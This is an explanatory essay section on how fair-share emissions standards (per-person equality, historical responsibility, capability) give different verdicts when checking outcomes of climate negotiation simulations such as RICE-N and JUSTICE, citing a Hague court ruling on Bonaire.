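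National courts have started to ask governments to quantify their fair share of emissions. In January 2026, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the Netherlands had violated the human rights of the inhabitants of Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean, by doing too little about climate change. Rebecca Walker and Nolwen Guilleman note in *Fair Share Obligations in Climate Change Litigation* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the court faulted the government for not quantifying its emission allowance from the remaining world budget. The case is under appeal. A government that must calculate its share still has to choose a formula and defend it.

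### Checking an agreement without an agreed standard

Suppose agents negotiate a deal under which North emits 80 of the remaining 200 billion tonnes and South emits 120. If regions settle any difference from their budgets at 50 dollars a tonne, the verdict depends on the rule:

| Standard | North's emissions compared with its budget | Payment due |
|---|---|---|
| Equality per person | 20 billion tonnes below | South owes North $1 trillion |
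| Responsibility since 1990 | 20 billion tonnes above | North owes South $1 trillion |
| Capability | 62 billion tonnes above | North owes South $3.1 trillion |
| Responsibility since 1850 | 130 billion tonnes above | North owes South $6.5 trillion |

Comparing simulated outcomes with a fair-share standard may achieve little if a modeller can pick the rule that gives the desired answer. Li and colleagues think it is arguably impossible for governments to agree on a single formula, and they expect countries to favour whichever one minimises their own burden. For instance, a country with a long industrial history might prefer a late starting year for counting past emissions, while India might stress the size of its population.

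However, a modeller who leaves out the check is still choosing a standard. A simulation without past emissions gives them a weight of zero, which is a rather extreme position that few of its users will notice. Some verdicts also hold despite disagreement about the right formula. Depending on the approach, Li and colleagues find that between 84 and 90 countries have used up their 1.5 °C budgets, and all the major developed countries are among them under every approach. A modeller can therefore report the gap under several standards and put most trust in the conclusions that hold under all of them.

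The stronger objection is that emissions budgets leave out too much to be the final standard of fairness. Li and colleagues don't count mitigation costs or climate damage, and they acknowledge that a welfare approach could lead to different allocations. Palau, a small island nation, has one of the lowest remaining budgets among countries with high human development because its past emissions per person were high. Few people would conclude that it should be among the first to pay. A climate model that calculates damage can show what the budget misses here, so the comparison can reveal problems with the budgets as well as with the simulated outcomes.

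Current simulations aren't well prepared for this comparison. RICE-N's fictitious regions have no emissions history, so researchers would have to invent one before applying a responsibility standard. JUSTICE represents real parts of the world, and researchers could add historical emissions to its results without retraining the agents. They would need to do this country by country before combining the figures into 12 regions, because otherwise one country's unused emissions budget could offset another's excess emissions in the same region.
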